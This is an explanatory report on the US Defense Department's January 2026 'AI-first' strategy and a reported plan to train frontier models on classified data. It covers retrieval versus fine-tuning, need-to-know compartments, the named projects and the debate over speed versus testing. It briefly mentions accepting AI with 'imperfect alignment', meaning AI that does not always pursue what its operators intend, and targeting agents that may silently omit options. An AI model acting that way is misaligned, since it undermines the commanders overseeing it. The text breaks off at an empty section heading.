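# The Pentagon's AI-first strategy and the plan to train AI models on classified data

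## What was reported in March 2026, and what does it mean to train on classified data?

On March 17, 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was planning to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The reporter, James O'Donnell, learned of the plan from a US defense official who spoke on background, so he could use the information but not name the official. The plan concerns large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. It especially concerns frontier models, which are the most capable general models of their time and come from companies such as OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. O'Donnell discussed the plan alongside a strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had issued two months earlier, ordering the military to become an "AI-first" force.

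O'Donnell reported that the Department was discussing secure environments in which companies could make versions of their models for military use. A copy of a company's model would be trained on classified data in a data center accredited for classified government projects. The Department would still own the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with the right security clearance. Before any of this, the official said, the Department wanted to find out how well models perform after training on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

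The only source for the plan is one unnamed official, and the Department did not comment. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* and Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* both retell O'Donnell's article without adding another source, and Engadget's writer adds a cautious "if true". The two retellings leave it a little unclear who would train the models. The Decoder says the AI companies would, while Engadget names the companies in one sentence and the Pentagon in another. O'Donnell described plans still under discussion, and the Department had not yet run a preliminary test or started a program.

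Still, the plan is plausible because the Department was already moving frontier models onto its classified networks. According to a Reuters story in Kyiv Post's *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told technology executives at a White House event in February 2026 that the military aimed to use advanced models on both unclassified and classified systems. Some models were already on classified systems. The Decoder mentions that they were used to analyze targets in Iran, and Engadget cites reports that the military used Anthropic's Claude in the capture of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

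The official's remarks in March were the first known sign that the makers of large language models might train them directly on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary of O'Donnell's reporting, earlier contracts had covered only older computer vision models (programs that pick out objects in images) and commercially available data. Engadget named OpenAI and xAI as the likely candidates, since both had recently signed agreements with the Department, and said Anthropic might be left out after its dispute with the government over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

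### Reading a secret document and training on it

A language model is, physically, a very large file of numbers. These numbers are its weights, and they determine what the model does with any text that a user gives it. Training is the process that sets them. A training program runs a passage through the model and looks at each word in turn (strictly, each word or piece of a word). It takes the probability *p* that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and computes a penalty, the loss:

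*L* = −log *p*

If the model gave the right word a 1% chance, the loss is about 4.6; at 50% it is about 0.7. The program then moves every weight *w* a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

*w* ← *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose a surveillance report contains the sentence "the unit moved after 36 hours". Each pass over that sentence makes "36" a slightly more probable continuation of "the unit moved after". Over billions of such steps a model picks up grammar, facts and habits of reasoning. Fine-tuning is more of the same, applied to a finished model with new data, and it is the obvious way to make a military version of a commercial model.

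In retrieval, a search program finds documents relevant to the user's question and adds their text to the model's input. The model uses that text to write its answer, and its weights don't change. According to The Decoder, before the plan, models "could only read classified data, not learn from it."

For example, an analyst might want to know how long a certain foreign missile unit usually stays at one site before it moves.

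With retrieval, the search program finds three surveillance reports on the unit in the archive and gives their text to the model. The model answers that the unit stays about 36 hours and names the three reports, which the analyst can open to check the answer. If a fourth report arrives tomorrow, the search program can find that one too.

With fine-tuning, engineers trained a copy of the model some months ago on several thousand surveillance reports, including the same three. The analyst types the question without attaching any reports, and the model answers "about a day and a half" from its weights alone. The answer may well be right, but the analyst has no report to check it against, and the model may have mixed up this unit's habits with those of a similar one. If the unit changed its routine last week, the answer will be wrong until engineers retrain the model or someone supplies the new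 report.

Fine-tuning is probably the worse way to look up a single fact. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, whereas training can draw on a whole archive and teach the model patterns that no single report states. A model might get better at recognizing what a unit does before it moves, or at interpreting a type of image that hardly exists outside classified collections. Engadget suggests that trained models could give more accurate and detailed answers about situations that resemble past events the public does not know of. A search program could also find the file on such an event and give it to the model, so the case for training is stronger where there is no particular file to find.

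Engineers can also combine the two by giving a fine-tuned model documents to read. They cannot easily reverse the training, however. An archivist can remove a report from all future answers by withdrawing it from the search system, but deleting it from a training set does not change a model that has already trained on it, because the report's influence is spread in tiny amounts over many weights.

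### Levels, need-to-know and cloud grades

This matters more for the military than for an ordinary company because of how governments restrict access to secrets. US rules sort classified information into three levels by how much its disclosure could harm national security: damage for confidential information, serious damage for secret, and exceptionally grave damage for top secret. A security clearance makes a person eligible to see information up to a given level.

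A clearance only makes people eligible to see classified information. Under the need-to-know rule, their work must also require it. Some information also sits in compartments, closed groups of secrets that often concern one intelligence source or one weapons program, and each compartment requires its own approval. Two officers with identical top secret clearances may therefore be unable to discuss most of their work with each other. The analyst in the example may read everything about the missile unit without being allowed to read anything about the submarine tracking it.

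In principle, retrieval can enforce these boundaries. The search program checks the analyst's permissions before it fetches anything, so a report from a compartment closed to the analyst never reaches the model. Doing this reliably is hard enough that some companies specialize in it. Fortune (2026) described a small group of them that help agencies use off-the-shelf models on confidential data without exposing the wrong information. Nicolas Chaillan, who founded one of them, Ask Sage, said the market was probably $2 billion.

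Fine-tuning removes that checkpoint, because every user queries the same weights, and the weights have no labels showing which secret came from which compartment. Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy efforts at Google and OpenAI, warned O'Donnell that a model shared across the Department could pass information to people without the clearance for it. The safeguards the official described, Department ownership of the data and clearances for company staff, address the separate risk of secrets reaching the companies.

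The Department also rates the cloud systems that run its data and models by "Impact Level" (IL), and three levels come up often in its AI plans. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* explains that IL5 is the highest level for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. IL6 is the standard a cloud system must meet to process classified data, which in the Department's usage means data up to the secret level. IL7 is less well defined. The Department's public cloud security guidance has traditionally stopped at IL6, but officials used the term IL7 in a spring 2026 press release about putting eight companies' technology on classified networks. DefenseScoop describes it as the strictest level, for cloud systems that handle top secret and other highly sensitive national security information.

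GenAI.mil, the portal that gives staff access to commercial AI models, works at IL5. More than 1.3 million people had used it by the spring, according to the same press release, but that figure doesn't count classified use. The training plan belongs at IL6 and above. An Impact Level certifies a place to store and process data, so permission to run a model in an IL6 system doesn't include permission to train it on the data held there.

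### The Department's two names and the officials in charge

Documents from this period call the same institution both the Department of Defense and the Department of War. On September 5, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14347, published in the Federal Register as *Restoring the United States Department of War* (2025). The order kept the Department of Defense and made "Department of War" a "secondary title" that officials may use in correspondence, public communications, ceremonies and executive-branch documents that have no statutory force, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025).

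Only Congress can change the Department of Defense's legal name to the Department of War, and in early December 2026 it had not finished doing so. On July 22 the House voted 216 to 212 to pass an annual defense bill that would make the change, the Associated Press reported in *House votes to adopt Department of War renaming in annual defense bill* (Freking, 2026). The House text would redirect the Department's titles across federal laws and records, while a Senate committee's version would amend only specified provisions of the US Code, according to EconoTimes' *Sean Parnell Urges Congress to Put ‘Department of War’ Name Into Law* (2026). In late October the new name still rested on the executive order alone. On December 3 the year's defense legislation still faced deadlines, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Defends Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth After Replacement Report* (2026).

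The office closest to the training plan, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), has also changed its name. It runs the Department's data and AI programs. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and in November the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office. Newsroom America (2026) lists the Department's announcement under November 13. Vincent (2026) points out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new name reflects no technical milestone. The office said its existing programs and partnerships would continue. The strategy and most related documents use the name CDAO.

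Cameron Stanley heads the office. Hegseth announced his appointment on January 12, 2026, in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas, MeriTalk reported. Stanley came from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, and before that was chief data officer for the under secretary of defense for intelligence and security, according to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *Leadership* page. That background is relevant to a plan to combine commercial models with intelligence data. Stanley was still in charge on November 24, when Vincent found that the office's new website named only him and a deputy, Andy Mapes, and no longer identified the other senior officials.

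Stanley's office, the CDAO, reports to Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, who is also the Department's chief technology officer. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the office under that post on August 14, 2025, to speed up the adoption of AI (Congressional Research Service, *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, 2025). In January 2026 the Department also grouped the CDAO with its other innovation offices under Michael (Department of War, *Overhaul of the DoW’s Innovation Ecosystem*). Michael has been the public spokesman for the effort to bring several companies' models onto classified systems, and was still speaking for it as under secretary in September 2026 (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Nobody has said publicly whether the official O'Donnell cited worked for Michael,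 for Stanley or elsewhere in the Department.

Hegseth, who is above them, was in an uncertain position by the end of the year. On December 3 Trump denied a Washington Post report that he had asked aides about possible replacements, according to Xinhua's *Trump denies report he is considering replacing Defense Secretary Hegseth* (2026). In November the House had stalled articles of impeachment against Hegseth by voting 211 to 204 to send them to a committee. The articles concerned the war with Iran and other military actions. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have said they may try again. A successor could rewrite or withdraw the "AI-first" strategy without asking Congress, because it is a secretary's memorandum and not a law.

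## What does the AI-first strategy commit the Department to do?

Hegseth signed the strategy on January 9, 2026. It is a six-page memorandum to the Department's senior leaders, the heads of its agencies and the combatant commanders, who run US military operations by region or function. The Department of War (2026) published it three days later, the day Hegseth presented it in his speech at SpaceX. The memorandum mixes precise instructions to named officials with a lot of exhortation.

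Hegseth opens the strategy by quoting Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Trump signed the order on January 23, 2025, to clear away earlier AI policies, according to *DOW To Become an 'AI-First' Warfighting Force*, a summary by the military technology association AFCEA. The AI Action Plan followed in July 2025 and said the United States "must aggressively adopt AI within its Armed Forces" to stay ahead (quoted in Steckler, 2026, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*). Hegseth added projects and deadlines to the direction set by the order and the plan.

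In June 2026 Trump made part of the strategy a presidential order, which a new defense secretary could not withdraw. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives the Department 120 days to change its purchasing so that it can quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors.

### Redesigning the work

On the last page, Hegseth writes that being "AI-first" means staff should ask how they would have designed a process or tactic if today's AI had existed at the time, then rebuild it that way. Adding AI to existing routines isn't enough. He made the same point in *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, saying the military will not win by sprinkling AI onto old tactics "like digital pixie dust".

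An example that Emil Michael gave Congress in May shows how demanding the definition is. *Statement by the Honorable Emil Michael* (Michael, 2026) describes how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps writes an operations order, which tells every unit what to do in a campaign. An order used to take six to nine months to write and run to more than 2,000 pages. With GenAI.mil, nine writers produced one for an exercise in six weeks. This was much faster, but the corps still produced the same kind of document. Someone designing the process today might ask whether commanders need 2,000 pages when a model could answer their questions from a plan that staff update every day.

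That kind of redesign is slow in any large organization. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, points out that the Army began developing a new fitness test in 2013 and settled on one in June 2025.

Hegseth sees military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and he expects AI to redefine military affairs within a decade. He argues that the United States starts ahead because of its computing power, AI companies, capital markets and two decades of data from combat and intelligence operations. But commercial models improve so quickly that a military using last year's model has already lost some of that lead. He therefore wants the Department to treat the speed at which it learns and adopts AI as decisive. He considers moving too slowly riskier than fielding AI with "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not always pursue what its operators intend.

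### The seven Pace-Setting Projects

The Pace-Setting Projects are Hegseth's main tool for speeding up the rest of the Department. GenAI.mil, one of the seven, already existed in January, and the public learned of the other six from the memorandum, according to DefenseScoop's *'Accelerate like hell'* (2026).

Swarm Forge pairs elite combat units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI and against enemies who have it. In January, troops at Camp Blanding in Florida sent four small drones, some carrying explosives, at a column of inflatable tanks. Potomac Officers Club, a group for defense contractors, reports that officials called this the first "kinetic" drone swarm on US soil, and that the CDAO chose 25 companies for a second event in June. The CDAO says it worked with Special Operations Command to take new drone capabilities from development to trained operators in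 90 days. But four drones is a small swarm, and Steckler found that swarms in Ukraine still need at least one pilot. The head of one drone company there told Steckler that the state of swarming was "overstated".

Agent Network develops AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, for planning campaigns and for the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The CDAO leads it with several regional commands, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The agents continuously search intelligence feeds and military networks and give commanders targeting options "within seconds", as Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reported in June. The Department says the agents don't select or strike targets on their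 own. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that they will work inside existing command systems such as the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software.

Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Developers test a system in simulated battles, improve it and test it again. Experience from real operations feeds back into the simulations.

The two intelligence projects are harder to interpret. Hegseth wants Open Arsenal to turn technical intelligence, which is knowledge about foreign weapons and equipment, into weapons "in hours not years". That seems achievable for a software update that lets a drone recognize a new enemy vehicle, but much less so for anything a factory has to build. Project Grant is supposed to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". This probably means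 using AI to adjust military moves and measure how an adversary reacts. Mapes repeated nearly the same phrase in May without explaining it.

GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents serve the Department's everyday work. In the memorandum, Hegseth promises GenAI.mil to all three million military and civilian staff "at all classification levels". At launch, the portal ran Google's Gemini with retrieval and web search, and only at IL5, according to the Department of War. The Department's January press release, *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, named xAI's Grok as a second model. Enterprise Agents will produce a playbook for building agents that handle administrative work, and is the only one of the seven projects whose main product is instructions for others.

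Each project has a single leader and a sponsoring organization. The leaders show their progress every month to Deputy Secretary Feinberg and Michael, and they have six months to get a first version to its eventual users. Hegseth told the SpaceX audience that the projects were neither "science projects" nor "governance boards". He wants quick attempts and expects some to fail. He also announced quarterly "combat labs", in which forces fight each other using drone swarms and AI agents.

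The CDAO must share whatever the projects build, such as data connections or computing capacity, with the rest of the Department. Every military department, combatant command and agency must also pick at least three projects of its own to follow the first seven. The CDAO ranks this second group by speed and impact.

### Deadlines

The table lists the orders that have deadlines and the calendar date of each deadline. All the deadlines count from January 9 except the one for speed measures, which Hegseth set only in his speech on January 12. "Components" are the Department's main parts, such as the military departments and the defense agencies.

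| Date in 2026 | Time allowed | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 8 | 30 days | Military departments and other components | Send the CDAO current catalogs of their data |
| February 8 | 30 days | Military departments, combatant commands and agencies | Choose at least three projects to follow the seven |
| February 8 | 30 days | Service chiefs and combatant commanders | Appoint an AI Integration Lead |
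| February 11 | 30 days from the speech | CDAO | Define measures of how fast the seven projects deploy AI |
| March 10 | 60 days | Components | Submit plans for hiring and developing AI staff |
| April 9 | 90 days | CDAO | Set benchmarks for "model objectivity" |
| July 8 | 180 days | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment | Put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services |
| July 9 | Six months | Leaders of the seven projects | Give a first demonstration in which future users operate the system |

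Of these orders, only the July 9 demonstrations require something that works. Most of the others call for a catalog, an appointment, a plan or a clause, which an office can produce without any soldier using AI differently.

The oddest commitment is to set benchmarks for "model objectivity", which Hegseth makes a main criterion for buying a model. He wants to exclude models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and he leaves the CDAO to work out how to measure objectivity.

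The CDAO must also arrange with vendors to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release. A senior officer on the Joint Staff must report to Hegseth every quarter on how the services are working AI into their plans for fighting.

### Orders, promises and slogans

Hegseth writes "I direct" or "I also direct" fifteen times in the memorandum, and those sentences are the best guide to what the Department must do. Nearly all name an official or group of officials who must act, even where they set no date. For example, program managers must buy AI systems with open interfaces, so that another company can connect its product without the original contractor's help. Six of the directions go to the CDAO alone, and it shares a seventh, on data sharing, with all the Department's components.

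These orders bind the Department's staff but cannot change a statute. The Barrier Removal Board that Hegseth created, which meets monthly, can waive only requirements not set by statute. The orders affect companies indirectly, through what the Department asks for when it buys. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a client briefing from the law firm Holland & Knight, advises contractors to expect the Department to judge them on how quickly they can update their models and connect them to its data.

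Much of the remaining text begins with "we must" or "we will" but assigns no one a task. For example, "weaponize learning speed" requires no particular action, so no one can fail to comply. The last page mentions "AI fitness standards", but the memorandum contains no test that units could pass or fail.

The strategy's commitment on compute, the processing power that AI runs on, is more than a slogan but less than an order. Hegseth promises "substantial resources" for it, from data centers to equipment at the front. He mentions money from the One Big Beautiful Bill, the tax and spending law of 2025, and a reserve held back from other budgets, but gives no total. He also wants to draw on private investment, new standards for secure data centers and the Genesis Mission, the administration's program for AI in science. Classified compute will probably be the slowest part. Kane and Chaudhry (2026)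 estimate in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that accrediting a Department-owned data center takes six to eighteen months, and more than two years for classified or complex systems. Any training on classified data would depend on such facilities.

The orders on talent are firmer. Components must use their special hiring and pay powers, and the under secretary for personnel has 30 days to approve, change or reject each hiring plan. By the end of June the Department was also recruiting a "War Force" of young technologists for two years each (Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). Kane and Chaudhry say a security clearance alone takes most of a year, so a recruit who needs one could spend much of the two years waiting.

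The memorandum's order to measure AI use may have the most force, because it affects commanders' budgets. The CDAO must track how much people use each AI system and how it affects their missions, and the Department is to use these figures as its main basis for deciding what to keep funding and what to drop. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI also face a budget review.

Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the Department will measure success by the rate of adoption and not by reliability or performance. This slightly overstates the problem, since Hegseth asks for mission impact as well as usage. But usage is far easier to count, because the server records it. By August 2026, GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users, who had built 100,000 custom agents, according to a former Google manager writing for the Center for a New American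 Security, or CNAS (2026). To measure mission impact, someone has to compare the work with how it went before, as Michael did with the operations order. If the CDAO has only usage figures when budgets are due, funding will be based on usage.

The published text is also incomplete. Hegseth orders the Department to accelerate the "special initiatives" in classified annexes, including one that he sent out separately with the memorandum. The Department has not published that annex, so a project missing from the six public pages may still exist.

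### The strategies of 2018 and 2023

The Department had published AI strategies before. *DOD Unveils Its Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019) announced the 2018 strategy on February 12, nearly four years before ChatGPT. That strategy relied on a new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to spread AI through the services, and one of its aims was to lead in military ethics and AI safety. The CDAO, which the Biden administration launched in late 2021, absorbed the center.

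The CDAO then wrote the 2023 strategy, which came out on November 2 of that year. According to the Department of the Air Force, it unified earlier guidance on data, analytics and AI. The strategy presented the work as a pyramid, with good data at the bottom and responsible AI at the top. It also aimed for faster adoption, so that goal was not new in 2026.

Hegseth added named projects with deadlines and threatened the budgets of those who fall behind. In his speech, he said the Department would now treat testing, security approvals and contracting rules as "operational risks" when they slow AI down, which shifts the burden of justification to officials who want to wait. He also redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" AI that the Department uses securely and within the law.

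The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, from April 2026, still names the 2023 strategy as a source of its authority, along with Hegseth's memorandum. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy into line with the memorandum, but set no deadline.

### Is speed the right goal?

The best argument for Hegseth's position starts from how slow the Department has been. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, writes in *The Last Supper Is Over* (2026) that the Department did not approve OpenAI's technology, even for unclassified work, until 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Sankar gains from faster buying, but Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the strategy, also write that a single security authorization can take 12 to 18 months.

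A delay like that can cancel out a lead in technology. Suppose a rival's models trail America's by six months, but its army puts each new model to use within one month. Its soldiers then get a new ability seven months after American companies first have it. If the Department takes 18 months, American soldiers get it eleven months later than their opponents. An expert quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* makes the same point about a three-month lead. Steckler cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's more general finding that states gain a military advantage from spreading a technology widely, and that inventing it first is not enough.

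The Department also has a real rival in China. According to CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper on AI alignment in national security, China's military has been looking to build language models into its command and intelligence systems. Steckler adds that a major war might leave no time to catch up, because the U.S. military would have to change its training, doctrine and supply chains while fighting.

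The war with Iran offers some evidence about what speed achieves. According to an intelligence official cited by Steckler, older image-recognition software raised the number of targets Maven could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. But Steckler judges that the bombing struggled to produce favorable strategic results, and compares it with Vietnam, where counts of sorties and bombs were a poor measure of success. Speed clearly helped the military do more of what it was already doing, but that alone doesn't meet Hegseth's own definition.

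Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, argue that competitive pressure harms judgment by making institutions less patient with deep evaluation and debate. Both work at the National Defense University, which is part of the Department, but they write in a personal capacity. They add that AI systems filter the information that reaches commanders and shape the options commanders see. If the technology spreads faster than the rules for it, AI may come to frame decisions about force without anyone having chosen that. They want military doctrine to specify where AI may inform or speed up a decision, and to keep responsibility with the commander.

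Annett and Giordano's essay is abstract and offers no cases, but Agent Network closely fits what it describes. The Department answers such worries by saying that commanders remain in charge of every decision. That establishes who approves a strike, but it does not address the essay's concern, because a commander who picks from a list that agents drew up in seconds may never learn what the agents left out.

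Kane and Chaudhry make a more practical objection. They agree that the Department had to clear away old barriers, and they say so plainly. But a waiver cannot produce a trained engineer, a data center or a reliable test. On testing they point out that Hegseth cut the staff of the Department's independent test office roughly in half in May 2025. In the latest public figures, from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts. Those figures predate the newer models, and Kane and Chaudhry concede that nobody outside the program can say whether the gap has closed. (Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI.)

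Even in a race, testing can save time, because an untested system that fails may be out of use for longer than the test would have taken. Paul Scharre, a military analyst who thinks the strategy "rightly focuses on speed", gives an example in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). In 2003 the Army's Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq. After the second, the military effectively took the Patriot out of use for the rest of the invasion. Scharre also doubts that ethics policies were ever the main obstacle to speed, and blames slow purchasing and a culture that resists change. If he is right, Hegseth's deadlines and budget reviews might help, but his attack on "utopian idealism" will speed up very little.

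A more basic objection is that rivals can copy the strategy. The writer for The Nation (2026) expects flawed weapons, high prices and a faster arms race. If China also decides that speed wins, both sides may cut testing without either gaining a lead. Supporters answer that a decisive advantage would be too important to risk losing, as one team argued in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*. That answer is strongest if the lead would last, and weaker for commercial AI models, which rivals can imitate within months.

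The administration has since made some concessions on testing. In NSPM-11, Trump made "assurance", which means ensuring that AI is reliable and controllable, one of four pillars of policy, alongside adoption. He gave the Department (working through the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard testing methods for review. Kane and Chaudhry welcome the order but note that it provides no money. They want Hegseth to make staff, compute, data and testing a separate Pace-Setting Project, with a single leader, a budget and two years to show results.

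## Does the strategy call for training on classified data?

The published strategy contains no order to train AI models on classified data. The words "train" and "fine-tune" don't appear in Hegseth's six pages, and the only change to a model he mentions is the ideological "tuning" he wants to keep out. He does order the Department to open its data, including classified data, to the people who build and use AI. Training would be one way to use that data, but Hegseth doesn't say whether he intended it.

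### The data orders in the memorandum

In the text the Department of War published, Hegseth says no other military can replicate the data from two decades of American operations. Rivals can buy or imitate a commercial model but can't get these records. To gain an advantage in AI from them, the Department has to combine them with models somehow.

The strategy's "Data Access" paragraph requires components to keep catalogs of their data "across all classification levels". A catalog entry describes a collection and how to reach it, while the data stays on its owner's system. In the earlier example of the missile unit, an engineer could learn from an entry that an archive of surveillance reports exists and how a program can connect to it, but the entry wouldn't contain the reports.

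Intelligence data must get "parallel treatment". Hegseth assigns this to the under secretary for intelligence and security, who had to set up "exploitation pathways" by February 8, the day the catalogs were due. Hegseth doesn't explain what these pathways are.

The CDAO may also direct the release of any Department data to "cleared users with valid purpose", consistent with security guidelines. An office that refuses a CDAO request has seven days to justify the refusal to Emil Michael, who also oversees the CDAO. Michael can fix the problem or pass it up to Deputy Secretary Feinberg. Hegseth calls the data advantage "meaningless if our developers and operators cannot exploit it".

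Much of this enforces older rules. The DoD Data Decrees come from the Department of Defense's *Creating Data Advantage* (2021), a memorandum that the deputy secretary of the time issued on May 5, 2021. There are five:

1. Share data as widely as possible and maximize the rights to use it, because all data is a resource for the whole Department.
2. List data in the Department's catalog, with specifications for connecting to it.
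3. Let programs fetch data automatically, through standard interfaces that no single company owns.
4. Store data so that it doesn't depend on particular hardware or software.
5. Protect data with the industry's best methods for checking identities, managing access, encryption and monitoring.

The deputy secretary wrote these to improve decisions "from the battlespace to the board room", a year and a half before ChatGPT appeared. They would help someone building a search program or a budget dashboard just as much as someone assembling a training set, who has to find data, obtain it and convert it into a usable form.

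The bigger change in 2026 was in enforcement, because Hegseth's CDAO can direct the release of data. Under the 2021 memorandum, the chief data officer had access to all of the Department's data but could only "facilitate the adjudication" of disputes over sharing it.

A companion memorandum, also dated January 9, gives a better idea of how the Department expected AI to use the data. In the Department of War's *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability* (2026), the deputy secretary's office told the CDAO to build a War Data Platform out of Advana, the Department's existing data and analytics system. The platform is meant to provide standardized access for "agentic AI and other applications". An agent with that access looks up data as it works, which is much closer to retrieval than to training. The platform is meant to start with routine data, namely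 the financial, purchasing, logistics and readiness records that the Department needs to pass an audit.

Lawyers at Holland & Knight reviewed both memoranda, and a third from the same day, for anything that would affect contractors. Their advice doesn't mention training on classified data.

### What Hegseth added in Texas

In the speech at SpaceX three days later, Hegseth complained that too much of the military's data sat behind "Title 10 or Title 50 stovepipes", where it was "invisible to operators, engineers and industry who could help us exploit it". The memorandum's "developers and operators" could all be government staff, but by including "industry" in the speech, Hegseth indicated that he wanted companies to see the data too.

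Hegseth also said that Feinberg could reassign or fire people who resist, or withhold money from their offices, as far as statutes allow. "Data hoarding is now a national security risk," he said. Officials who guard compartments have usually had more to fear from letting a secret out than from keeping it in. Now they can also lose their jobs for refusing to share data, even if they have a good reason.

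Under the memorandum, the CDAO's power extends to "any" Department data. Hegseth was more careful in his Texas speech, promising AI developers all "appropriate" data and using the same word for intelligence. He didn't say who decides what is appropriate.

### Title 10 and Title 50

The stovepipes take their names from two parts of the US Code, the collection of federal statutes. Title 10 covers the armed forces. Title 50 covers war and national defense more broadly, including the intelligence agencies. Officials use "Title 10" as shorthand for military operations and "Title 50" for intelligence work, each of which has its own chain of command, funding and oversight in Congress.

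The line between them has never been clear. Wall (2012) opens a law journal article on the subject with the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. Leon Panetta, then head of the CIA, described the raid as a covert "Title 50" operation that the president commanded through him, but he also said that "the real commander" was the admiral in charge of the special operations forces. Military forces had carried out an intelligence operation, and lawyers were soon arguing again over which set of rules applied.

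The label matters because it determines who supervises and who pays. The armed services committees in Congress oversee traditional military activities, however secret (DeVine, 2022, *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*). On funding, Title 50's definition of the National Intelligence Program, reproduced on govinfo, excludes intelligence gathering by the military departments "solely for the planning and conduct of tactical military operations".

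Two pictures of the same missile launcher can therefore belong to different systems. If an Army brigade films the launcher with a drone to plan an attack, the video falls on the military side. A photograph from a national spy satellite probably falls on the intelligence side, even though the agency that runs the satellite is also part of the Department. Both an analyst and an engineer training a model to recognize launchers would want both pictures.

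The U.S. Army's September 2025 memorandum *Army Data Modernization and Centralization to Vantage* applies the "Title 10" label to data. It makes a platform called Vantage the Army's central place for "Title 10 data, feeding AI algorithms". This centralizes military data but does not connect it with intelligence data.

It isn't clear how much of the barrier is law and how much is habit. In the Department's own news story on the speech, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Lopez replaced the two titles with "[legal] stove pipes." But *A New Framework for Cyber Operations* (2024) calls the divide a "misnomer" and "fully obsolete" for modern cyber operations, which mix attacks, influence and intelligence collection. Hegseth can order his staff to drop a habit, but neither he nor his Barrier Removal Board can waive a statute.

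Hegseth's memorandum assigns general data to the CDAO and intelligence data to a different official. In June's NSPM-11, the White House told the defense and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency to start "joint AI data and model exchanges" across separate secure networks within 120 days. That order had to come from the president because the director of national intelligence doesn't work for Hegseth.

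### How reporters connected the plan to the strategy

In MIT Technology Review, O'Donnell discussed the training plan alongside the Department's new "AI-first" agenda, but wrote only that Hegseth's January memorandum had spurred the military to adopt more AI in general. Engadget connected the two more directly, writing that the plan, if true, "wouldn't come as a surprise" given the goal of an "AI-first" force. Neither outlet reported that Hegseth had ordered the training.

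Engadget's inference is reasonable up to a point, since a military that wants AI in everything it does will probably want AI with knowledge of its work. But the same goal would fit almost any military AI project, from drone swarms to a chatbot for travel claims, so we can't tell from it where this project came from.

In the weeks after the memorandum, officials described their classified work as deploying models rather than training them. One told Reuters in February, according to Kyiv Post, that the Pentagon was "moving to deploy frontier AI capabilities across all classification levels". Hegseth had already promised in Texas that leading models would be on every classified network "very soon". Deploying a model means installing a finished one where staff can use it, which doesn't change its weights.

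### Could it be an order after all?

The best textual argument that Hegseth ordered the training rests on the word "exploitation", which he uses repeatedly and never defines. In intelligence work, the word has long meant turning raw material into something useful, such as by finding missile launchers in a satellite photograph. "AI exploitation" could mean running a finished model over the photographs or letting an agent search the archive. It could also mean training, particularly since Hegseth wants "developers" to exploit the data, and much of what AI developers do with large archives is train models on them.

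But a word broad enough to include training isn't an instruction to train. When Hegseth wants something specific from the Department, he usually says so and names the official responsible, as he did for data catalogs, hiring plans and the rule that new models should arrive within 30 days of release. Training the most capable commercial models on classified data would be a much bigger step than any of these, and it would be strange for him to leave readers to infer it from one noun.

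The classified annex is harder to rule out as a source of the training plan. A program to train models on classified data would fit among the "special initiatives" that Hegseth wants accelerated there. But the unnamed official told O'Donnell in March, two months after Hegseth's order to accelerate, that the Department was still discussing the training environments and wanted to try unclassified data first, which doesn't fit an accelerated program very well. The official was also willing to describe the plan to a reporter, which would be reckless if it came from a classified document. Neither point is proof, since officials do leak and slow starts are normal for the Department. The annex could change the answer, but no public evidence suggests that it contains the training plan.

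### What the orders permit

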